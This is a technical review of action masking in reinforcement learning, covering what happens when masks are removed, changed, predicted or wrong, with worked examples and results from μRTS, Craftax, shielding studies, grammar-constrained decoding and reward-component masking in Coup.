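A masked policy depends only on the differences between the logits of allowed actions. Subtracting 10 from all of those logits would leave its probabilities unchanged, so the correct masked gradient does not train the network to keep the logits of disallowed actions below those of allowed ones. This has no effect on behaviour while the mask is on. Once the mask is removed, the agent picks a disallowed action with probability 1 − Z(s), where Z(s) is the total probability the unmasked policy gives to allowed actions in state s.

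### How much probability leaks (author's working)

Suppose a state has three allowed actions and one disallowed action, each with its own logit starting at 0. Under the correct gradient, the changes to the allowed logits sum to zero, so those logits might end up at 3, −1.5 and −1.5. The masked policy then picks the best action 97.8 percent of the time, and little gradient remains. The disallowed logit is still 0, so the disallowed action ranks above two of the allowed ones.

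Without the mask, the four exponentials are 20.09, 0.22, 0.22 and 1, so the disallowed action has a probability of 1/21.53, or 4.6 percent. If there are forty disallowed actions with logits of 0, their total probability is 40/60.53, or 66 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent would require raising the best action's logit from 3 to about 8.3, but this would barely improve the masked policy.

If every state had the same leak, it would add up over an episode as follows:

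| | One disallowed action | Forty disallowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disallowed action per step | 4.6% | 66% |
| Average steps needed for 100 allowed actions | 105 | 295 |
| Chance of 10 steps without a disallowed action | 62% | 0.002% |
| Chance of 100 steps without a disallowed action | 0.9% | practically 0 |

The agent in the first column loses about 5 percent of its time if disallowed actions do nothing, and almost never survives 100 steps if they are fatal.

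When the mask is removed, the policy puts the most probability on disallowed actions in states where only one action is allowed. During training, the masked policy gives that action a probability of 1 whatever the logits are, so the policy gradient is zero and the network learns nothing there about which action to take. In Craftax, for example, the mask allows only "do nothing" while the player sleeps. Without the mask, a network with equal logits for all 43 actions would choose it 2.3 percent of the time.

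An agent that always takes the action with the highest logit avoids the leak in the four-action example, because the logit of 3 is still the highest. It will choose a disallowed action if that action's logit is above all the allowed ones, which can happen from the start of training. Huang and Ontañón initialize their output layer with a scale of 1, so the logits don't all begin near zero. A disallowed logit of 2 adds about 7.4 times as much to the softmax denominator as a logit of 0.

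### Lost steps in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón trained agents on the harvesting task with the correct masked gradient, then evaluated them without the mask. The table compares their returns with those of the masked agents and the best agents trained with a penalty. It also gives the average number of times per game that the agents without a mask selected an invalid cell or a unit that wasn't theirs.

| Map | Return, mask on | Return, mask removed | Invalid cells | Units not its own | Best return with a penalty |
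|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.53 | 63.57 | 17.57 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.93 | 128.76 | 7.75 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.32 | 165.12 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.37 | 150.06 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Games last at most 200 steps, so the agents wasted at least 40 percent of their steps on the smallest map and at least 75 percent on the two largest.

Huang and Ontañón conclude that these agents still do significantly better than agents trained with a penalty. This is true on the three larger maps. On the 4×4 map, however, agents with a penalty of 0.01 reached 40, a result omitted from their summary. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 also selected an invalid cell at most 0.02 times per game on any map. They would be the safer agents if an invalid choice did damage instead of wasting a step, although they collected almost nothing on the larger maps.

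The agents trained with masking had learned a good deal about which units they could use. On the largest map, a randomly chosen cell contains a usable unit 0.35 percent of the time. With the mask removed, the trained agents chose a usable unit in about 24 percent of steps, assuming that games ran for the full 200 steps. By the author's calculation, a single usable cell with a logit of 5.2 among 574 unusable ones at 0 would give the same rate. Untrained logits could therefore account for all of the agents' unusable choices. In the roughly 49 steps per game when they chose a usable unit, the agents earned 17 points, so they still harvested competently in those steps.

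*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* reports a much worse result on the same task. Hou and colleagues trained their agents for twice as long. After they removed the mask, the agents trained with the correct gradient barely worked on the 4×4 map and earned nothing on the other three. They attribute this to the difference between the correct and the naive gradient, but that difference can't explain why Huang and Ontañón's agents, also trained with the correct gradient, kept returns of 17 to 26.

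The longer training is not an obvious explanation either. In Huang and Ontañón's experiment, the return without the mask first reached 40 after 76 percent of training on the 4×4 map and after 94 percent on the 10×10 map. The final averages are below 40, so probably only some runs reached it, but the unmasked policy was apparently still improving late in training. Each study had four runs per setting, so it is unclear how much useful behaviour a policy usually keeps when the mask is removed.

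### The collapse in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues report a far larger drop. In Craftax, their agents trained only with a mask scored between 30.4 and 45.6 with the true mask, depending on the network, and −0.9 without it. Scores fell from about 19 or 20 to between −0.8 and −0.9 in Craftax-Classic, and from 0.9 or 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3 in MiniHack.

The paper describes this test as removing the mask, but the low scores come from a column labelled as evaluation with predicted masks. An appendix attributes the collapse to the agents' lack of a classification head, the part of the network that predicts the mask. The paper doesn't specify what replaced the missing predictions, so these scores are not clearly comparable with the μRTS results, where the agents ran with no mask.

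The scores also suggest that something more than a missing mask was involved (author's working). In Craftax, losing a point of health lowers the return by 0.1, and each achievement raises it by at least 1. An agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing gets a return of −0.9. An agent that wasted most of its steps on actions with no effect should still complete an easy achievement now and then, but all three networks averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.0 between runs. A faulty mask that kept blocking useful actions would explain this more easily than no mask.

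The MiniHack scores are ambiguous for another reason. The agent earns 1 for reaching the stairs, and by default it loses 0.01 for a disallowed action that doesn't use up a turn. A return of 0.2 could mean that the agent succeeded in a fifth of its episodes, or that it always succeeded but took 80 penalized actions on the way.

### How shared features raise disallowed logits

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network representing states where an action is allowed much like states where it isn't. The features for the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8, which, in their account, left the network unable to tell when the action was allowed. Without a mask, the correlation for "descend" fell to about 0.3.

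These shared features can lead the agent to try invalid actions once the mask is removed, even if every logit starts at 0 (author's working). Suppose the logit of "descend" is φ(s)·w_a, and training raises it from 0 to 5 at a staircase. The logit then also rises to 4 in a corridor whose features overlap with those of the staircase by 0.8. If the allowed actions in the corridor have logits of 3, −1.5 and −1.5, an agent without the mask tries to descend there 73 percent of the time. If it always takes the action with the highest logit, it tries to descend every time.

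An appendix reports a direct measurement of this effect. During the first 200 million frames, agents trained only with a mask gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it is disallowed, compared with 0.023 for an untrained network with 43 actions. Masked training therefore made this invalid choice at least ten times more likely. The mask keeps training from suppressing "descend" before the agent reaches a staircase, but it also allows the logit to rise where the action is useless.

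The network may still be able to distinguish the states despite the correlation. Two feature vectors of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8 point in directions 37 degrees apart, and a linear layer can give them very different logits. By the author's calculation, this takes weights about 1.7 times as large as producing the same difference in logits with an overlap of 0.4. The larger problem is that masked training does not push the network toward such weights.

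### Why the two studies differ

Masked agents probably did so much worse in Craftax than in Huang and Ontañón's experiment partly because of the evaluation method and partly because disallowed actions do more harm in Craftax. In the μRTS task, the opponent's units stand still and a wrong choice wastes one of 200 steps. In Craftax, monsters attack and the player needs food, drink and sleep, so wasted steps are more dangerous. The mask also blocks steps into lava, although the appendix describes disallowed actions as having no effect. Touching lava ends the episode in Craftax-Classic, and an agent that always trained with the mask has never had to avoid it.

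The masks also cover different parts of the action. In μRTS, the mask covers only the acting unit and the attack target. The agents learned what a unit should do, and in which direction, without masking, so removing the mask doesn't affect those choices. In Craftax, the mask covers the whole action, including movement, crafting and fighting.

Based on the number of disallowed actions, we would expect the opposite. On the largest μRTS map, about 574 of 576 cells are usually unusable, compared with 35 to 38 of 43 actions in Craftax. How often an action's status changes may matter more. The base in μRTS never moves and the worker stays near it, so a high logit learned for those cells is usually right in the next state too. In Craftax, "descend" becomes useless one step away from a ladder, so the same generalization does harm.

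Architecture probably explains little of the difference. Huang and Ontañón used a small convolutional network, while Zabounidis and colleagues saw nearly the same collapse with feedforward, recurrent and hybrid networks. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Predicting the mask

If the true mask won't be available after training, the network can learn to predict it. Zabounidis and colleagues call this feasibility classification. They add one small output per action to the policy network, which estimates the probability that the action is allowed. The true mask provides the correct answers during training, and the total loss is

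PPO loss + λ · classification loss

with λ = 10. The policy and the classifier share their hidden layers, so the classification loss also trains the features to separate the states. After training, the program blocks every action whose estimate is not above 0.5.

Most actions are disallowed in most states, so a classifier can score well by getting the easy cases right. The first version of the loss, focal loss, therefore reduces the weight of confident correct predictions by multiplying each term by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. A prediction with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.5 gets 0.25.

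Focal loss still treats an error about the agent's favourite action like an error about one it would never choose. The second version, the KL-balanced loss, adds a weight for how much a wrong prediction changes the policy:

w_a = π(a | s) · | log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s) |

Here π_true uses the true mask and π_pred uses the predicted one. The program then scales the weights to sum to one in each state. Blocked actions have a logit of −20 in this calculation.

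By the author's calculation, wrongly blocking the best action in the four-action example gives that action a weight of about 18 before scaling. The weight is 0.9 for wrongly allowing the disallowed action and 0.2 for wrongly blocking one of the poor allowed actions. The weights depend on the policy's preferences, not on how much harm an error could do. A step into lava would get a small weight if the policy gave it a low probability, even though wrongly allowing it could be fatal.

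The table shows the returns in Craftax:

| Network | Mask only, true mask | Mask only, predicted mask | KL-balanced, true mask | KL-balanced, predicted mask | Trained without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| Recurrent | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

Under predicted masks, focal loss alone reached only 13.7, 27.5 and 21.2. The KL-balanced loss also reduced the feature correlation to about 0.4.

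In experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, the hybrid network scores 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 without it, a drop of about 11 percent. The drop is about 4 percent for the recurrent network and close to zero for the feedforward one. They report a 2 percent loss for deploying without the true mask, but that figure compares the hybrid network's 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent that never had a mask.

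If the mask won't be available after training, an agent trained without one from the start reaches roughly the same final return in Craftax. According to the paper, predicted masks match this performance but don't exceed it, and an appendix reports that training with the true mask doesn't produce a better predictor. The advantages of training with a mask and then using a predicted one are that the agent avoids the long period in which it hardly ever descends, and that people can inspect and correct the predicted mask.

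The predictor is right about 99 percent of the time, while always answering "disallowed" would be right 81 to 88 percent of the time in Craftax. With 43 actions per state, a 1 percent error rate means an average of 0.43 errors per step, or at least one error in about a third of states if errors are independent (author's working). Zabounidis and colleagues also note that the policy trains under the true mask, so training never exposes it to the predictor's mistakes. They suggest training a separate policy output that uses only predicted masks, but they don't test it.

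### Training the policy to avoid disallowed actions

Another approach is to train the unmasked policy itself while the mask still selects the actions. Hou and colleagues tested two such updates in μRTS. Their composite version, which has the same gradient as naive masking, kept a return of roughly 30 after they removed the mask. Their off-policy version, which optimizes the unmasked policy, did best. (They write that Huang and Ontañón had already found an advantage for naive masking after removal, but Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from agents trained with the correct gradient.)

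PPO's clipping may explain why the off-policy version performs so well (author's working). The PPO ratio divides the new unmasked probability by the old masked one, so while Z(s) is below 0.8, only actions with a positive advantage produce a gradient, and each of those updates lowers every disallowed logit. Hou and colleagues report that the divergence between the two policies starts high and shrinks during training, as expected if Z(s) is approaching one.

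Naive masking is less dependable because its extra term can raise the logits of disallowed actions when returns are negative. The μRTS task has no negative rewards, so the result of 30 is not evidence that naive masking produces a safer policy in general.

Adding a reward penalty for disallowed actions to masked training changes nothing, because the agent never takes those actions. A designer could instead add a loss term that penalizes the total probability the unmasked policy gives to disallowed actions, 1 − Z(s) (author's working). With a fixed positive weight, this term lowers every disallowed logit without the agent having to try the action. Hou and colleagues' composite objective contains a similar term, but they don't test it with a fixed weight.

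The mask can also come off before training ends, so that the agent learns from its mistakes. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six grid tasks in which the agent can't see the full state, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. They compute a shield in advance and apply it as an action mask. Their agents learn with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. In two of the settings, the shield is fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. It then either switches off at once or applies with a probability that falls gradually from one to zero. An episode can contain at most one safety violation, and the counts are averages over the six tasks:

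| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The agents in the second row committed all their violations after the switch, in about 47 percent of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Agents trained without a shield committed violations in 63 percent of all training episodes. Shielded training alone had therefore taught the agents little about safety. Even with thousands more training episodes, they ended with half as many violations as agents that never had a shield.

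Phasing the shield out worked far better, possibly because the agent makes mistakes at a rate it can learn from (author's working). The count of 27 is low partly because the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions, so the 5 violations after learning are the better measure. With a leak of 4.6 percent per step, a 100-step episode has a 37 percent chance of containing an unsafe action if the shield applies 90 percent of the time, and a 99 percent chance if the shield is off. Most episodes with the partial shield therefore still run to the end, and the agent sees what success looks like. On steps without the shield, the gradient also covers every logit, so an allowed action that turns out well lowers the logits of the disallowed ones.

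Two features of these experiments probably helped. Several of the tasks penalize a violation by 1,000, a much stronger signal than a wasted step. The agents in the switch-off tests also received a list of the states they might be in, which the shield uses to make its decisions, and they still received it after the shield was removed. An agent couldn't learn to reproduce a mask that depends on information missing from its inputs.

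Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield when it is too cautious and an occasional violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. The shield has to stay on if even 5 violations are too many.

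## What happens when the mask is changed rather than removed

A designer who keeps the mask may still have to change it. A new safety rule can tighten the mask by blocking an action the agent used to take. A repair can loosen it by making a broken machine available again. A move to another factory can do both, replacing one mask with another.

### Tightening, loosening and swapping (author's working)

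In the earlier example, the state has three allowed actions with logits 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and the agent almost always picks the first. If a new rule blocks that action, the odds between the other two stay the same, so the agent picks each half the time. One may be much better than the other, but the agent tried each in only about 1 percent of its recent visits, so it had little data to tell them apart.

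Tightening the mask also spoils decisions made before the agent reaches the restricted state. An agent that learned to go left at a fork for a reward of 10 keeps going left after a new mask blocks that reward, and gets 4 when it could get 6 on the right. Its critic still predicts 10. Because PPO uses these predictions in place of later rewards, training overestimates the value of routes to the restricted state until the critic adapts.

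Q-learning needs less new experience when the mask changes. The mask doesn't affect what an action does, so the stored transitions are still correct, and the program can repeat its backups on them with the new mask. At the fork, one backup lowers the value of Left from 10 to 4. Reusing transitions this way works only if the agent has tried the remaining actions often enough and the program uses one-step returns, since longer returns include choices made under the old mask. The old optimal values are also upper limits on the new ones, because removing actions can't raise the best achievable return.

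Loosening the mask requires new data for both kinds of agent, because neither has ever taken the newly allowed actions. In the policy network, a new action with a logit of 0 gets a probability of 4.6 percent next to the three actions above. If it were competing with an action whose logit is 10, the agent would pick it about once in 22,000 visits and might never learn that it is better. Q-learning includes the new action's untested estimate in the maximum as soon as the mask allows the action. If that estimate is too high, the agent tries the action and corrects the estimate, but it discovers that an estimate is too low only by exploring.

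Swapping can be worse than either change alone. If the new mask blocks the action with a logit of 3 and allows an untested one with a logit of 0, the untested action gets a probability of 69 percent, fifteen times as much as after loosening alone. If the old actions are still safe for a while, the designer can avoid this by loosening the mask first, letting the agent learn about the new actions, and then tightening it.

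| Change | Policy-gradient agent can reuse | Policy-gradient agent must relearn | Q-learning agent can reuse | Q-learning agent must relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Odds between the remaining actions | Earlier choices and the critic | Stored transitions | Values of earlier states, mostly from old data |
| Loosening | Odds between the old actions | Logits of the new actions, then the critic | Values of the old actions, as lower limits | Values of the new actions, from new data |
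| Swapping | Odds between actions that both masks allow | All of the above | Transitions for actions that both masks allow | All of the above |

### Masking each step or conditioning on the whole sequence

After a mask is tightened, the old episodes that contain no newly blocked action do not have the same distribution as samples from the new policy. Keeping only those episodes conditions on the whole sequence being allowed, while a mask is applied one step at a time.

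Suppose the agent first chooses A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and that 1 percent of continuations (by probability) are allowed after A and all of them after B. Both choices can lead to an allowed sequence, so a step-by-step mask permits both, and the agent picks A 90 percent of the time. Filtering whole sequences instead keeps 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the probability through A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 through B, so A begins 0.009/0.109, or about 8 percent, of the sequences that remain.

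To sample from the filtered distribution one step at a time, the agent has to weight each action by c(s, a), the probability that the unmasked policy would complete an allowed sequence after taking it:

P(a | s, allowed sequence) ∝ π(a | s) · c(s, a)

The quantity c is an action value for a task that gives a reward of 1 for finishing an allowed sequence. A step-by-step mask replaces c with 1 wherever c is above zero.

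Conditioning is the better choice when the original policy's preferences between whole sequences are worth keeping. It doesn't maximise reward, and when the environment's transitions are random, it would also favour lucky ones, which the agent can't control. Most of the evidence comes from text generation, which has no such randomness outside the model. Programs that use a language model to produce valid code or data often mask every token that would break a formal grammar, which tightens the mask because the model was trained without one.

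Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a mask, it did so about 90 percent of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among strings starting with 0. The masked model produced a string ending in 1 only 30 percent of the time, because it gives 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and once it has picked 0, the mask forces it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar to calculate the distortion for a model that gives every string the same probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should appear 1/17 of the time, but with the mask it appears half the time.

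Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and estimates c from its own samples. Each time the model writes a string, the program records how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. They prove that the estimates converge to the exact values, though this can be slow in practice. They tested Mistral-7B on 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, with 2,000 samples each. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced only 69 to masking's 363, because ASAp converged slowly and the mask happened to favour the most likely answer. Matching the model's own distribution helps only to the extent that the model gives correct answers high probability.

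The gap between masking and conditioning depends on how much c varies. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two agree at a given step exactly when c is the same for every token the mask allows. The paper measures the gap by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the first choice between A and B, the gap is about 0.82. With Qwen3-8B, it was between 0.17 and 0.68 on small sets of valid JSON and 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets. The unmasked model would write a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.418 for the same bracket language, so the number evidently depends on the set-up.

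Looking one token ahead reduced that 0.418 to 0.359, and computing c exactly reduced it to 0.014. Nie and colleagues also show that exact computation is intractable for grammars in general, and that the one-token method can make the JSON results worse. Another option is to backtrack when the model reaches an error. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes two extremes of this approach: masking, which goes back one token, and ASAp, which starts again from the beginning. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent token the model was uncertain about, so it trades some accuracy for speed.

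The alternative is to retrain the model for the new mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without any example answers. A frozen reference model scores each output by how likely the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, retraining raised scores by an average of 9.8 points when the model always chose the most probable allowed token. This supports the view that a policy trained without a restriction performs worse under it, and that retraining can recover some of the lost performance.

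### Masks that vary at random

In Boutilier and colleagues' model of randomly available actions, the backup averages over the sets that the agent might find in a state:

V(s) = E over available sets [ max over available a of ( R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ) ]

If each action is available independently of the others, the program can compute a state's value without going through every possible set of available actions. It sorts the actions by value and weights each value by the probability that the action is available and all better ones are not. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 4, the first two are each available half the time, and the last is always available. The state is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.5. A backup that ignores availability would value the state at 10.

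That error can change what the agent does one step earlier. In an example by Boutilier and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is or go to a second state, for a reward of 1/2 either way. From the second state it must return, for a reward of 1 if the action "Up" is available and 0 otherwise. An agent that assumes "Up" is always available goes to the second state every time. If "Up" is available with probability p, going there and back earns 1/2 + p over two steps, while staying earns 1, so the agent should stay whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, ignoring availability reduces its average reward per step by 40 percent.

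Q-learning can learn the right values without knowing the probabilities. When the agent arrives in a state, the program takes the maximum over the actions available at that moment, and many such updates produce the average. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the optimal values under these conditions:

- At least one action is always available, and availability depends only on the current state.
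- Rewards are bounded.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, which also means that the agent has to keep trying every action.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the effect of action availability on a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area. A bridge is open with probability p, each of the other roads is open half the time, and the driver can wait at a fixed cost. When p is low, the best policy uses more alternative routes. Trip times rise gradually for a driver who plans for closures, whom they contrast with a driver who assumes that every road is open. They also report using a deep Q-network with recorded action sets in advertising and recommendation, but give no figures.

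Their convergence proof covers values stored in a table, and Chandak and colleagues show that convergence can fail when states share weights. In their counterexample, every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero. The estimate for moving right is θ in the left-hand state and 2θ in the right-hand state, and θ starts at −5. The program repeatedly learns from one move to the right, after which moving left is unavailable. Each update pulls θ toward 2θ, so θ falls without limit. If the backup ignored availability, it would use the higher estimate for moving left, and θ would settle at −4, which is still wrong.

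The example is extreme, since the program learns from a single transition with no discounting. With discounting, θ still diverges for any γ above 0.5, by the author's calculation. Chandak and colleagues use this to argue for policy gradients, because their convergence result for masked policies also holds when a neural network represents the policy.

Training under varying masks should also prepare an agent for a tighter mask (author's working). Whenever the best action is unavailable, the agent has to try the others, so it collects data about them that it would not collect under a fixed mask. But its values depend on how often each action was available during training. If "Up" becomes available 10 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, the agent's ranking of actions in the second state is still right, but it has to relearn whether to go to that state.

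### When the mask is wrong

A mask can block an action the agent needs or allow one that does harm. When it wrongly blocks an action, the agent loses the reward that action would have brought. If the errors are random, an agent blocked from taking a staircase can try again on the next step. But if a classifier computes the mask from the agent's observation, it will repeat the error as long as the observation stays the same.

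A wrongly allowed action has no effect unless the policy picks it, but picking it once may be enough to end the episode. Suppose the mask wrongly allows a fatal action in 1 percent of steps, and the policy picks that action with a probability of 5 percent in those steps. About 5 percent of 100-step episodes would then end in a fatal choice.

This difference matters when the program turns a classifier's estimate into a mask. If p is the estimated probability that an action is really allowed, and the agent would take the action if it could, allowing it makes sense when

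p · gain > (1 − p) · harm

If an action gains 10 reward when it is allowed and loses 100 when it is not, its expected reward is positive only when the probability that it is allowed is above about 0.91. If a mistake loses only 0.1, the probability only has to be above about 0.01 (author's working). Zabounidis and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for every action.

The clearest measurements of how mask errors affect return come from running the same trained agents once with the true mask and once with a predicted one. In Craftax, the predicted mask lowers the return of agents trained with the KL-balanced loss by at most about 11 percent. With focal loss, it lowers return by 53 percent for the hybrid network, 44 percent for the feedforward network and 30 percent for the recurrent network. In Craftax-Classic, agents lose 1.4 to 5.5 points with focal loss and at most 0.6 with the KL-balanced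 loss. In MiniHack, agents lose nothing with either loss.

Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a classifier should be most accurate on actions that are rarely allowed but necessary, such as descending a staircase. They expect errors about common actions, such as movement, to matter little. The returns don't test this directly, because they reflect the combined effects of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing actions. Treating movement errors as minor is also risky, since their mask blocks steps into lava. Most disallowed actions in Craftax do nothing, so these experiments provide little evidence about masks that wrongly allow a harmful action.

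These tests change only the mask, not the rules of the game. Zabounidis and colleagues expect predicted masks to be most useful when a policy moves from a simulator, where the true mask is easy to compute, to a physical robot, but all their experiments run in simulation. They also expect errors in the training labels to make the predictor worse, but they don't test this.

### Masking rewards instead of actions

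Blocking an action is all or nothing. With strategy masking, the method by Keane and colleagues that splits the reward into components, a designer can make a behaviour more or less attractive after training. The designer does this by changing the weights mₖ in the sum that ranks the actions:

Σₖ mₖ · Qₖ(s, a)

Here Qₖ is the value learned for component k. The backup uses the same weights to pick the next action with the highest weighted sum, and each component then learns from its own reward and its own value for that action.

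Their test game, Coup, shows why a designer might prefer this to an action mask. A player who takes three coins claims to hold the Duke card, whether or not they have it, and other players can challenge the claim. An action mask could forbid every lie, since the program knows the agent's cards, but it couldn't discourage lying without forbidding it.

Keane and colleagues first trained two agents for a million games each, one rewarded for winning and lying and the other for winning and challenging. According to the text, each agent collected most of its reward from the two components it was trained on, but in the table the second agent gets 9.10 percent of its reward from lying and 0.79 percent from challenging. The column labels for lying and challenging are probably swapped, since exchanging them would make the table match the text for both agents.

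The more important experiment changes the weights after training. A third agent trained with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else, but still learned a value for lying. Keane and colleagues then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, the agent lied in up to 70 percent of its actions, and its win rate fell steadily as the weight increased. With negative weights, it rarely lied and its win rate hardly changed. Harder opponents lowered the win rate overall, but the pattern was similar.

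In theory, this should work without retraining (author's working). If the component values are exact, their sum under the new weights is the old policy's value under the new reward. Choosing the action with the highest sum then does at least as well under the new reward as the old policy did. For example, suppose a lie has a value of 6 for the winning component and 2 for the lying component, while an honest move has values of 5.5 and 0.5. With a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on lying, the totals are 6 and 5.5, so the agent lies. Changing the weight on lying to −1 makes the totals 4 and 5, so the agent chooses the honest move.

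However, the new policy may not be the best one for the new weights. The honest move's value of 0.5 includes the effect of lies that the old policy would tell later, which the reweighted agent may no longer tell. The agent's values are therefore out of date, as a critic's are after the mask tightens. The guarantee also assumes that opponents don't adapt, but they could stop challenging the agent if they learned that it rarely lies.

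Keane and colleagues list further limits. The method works only with value-based algorithms, and the designer has to identify the behaviour and give it a reward before training. Each extra component tended to require a larger network. They don't know which training weight best prepares an agent for later changes, but suggest 0, because otherwise the agent would abruptly be punished for behaviour it was rewarded for in training.
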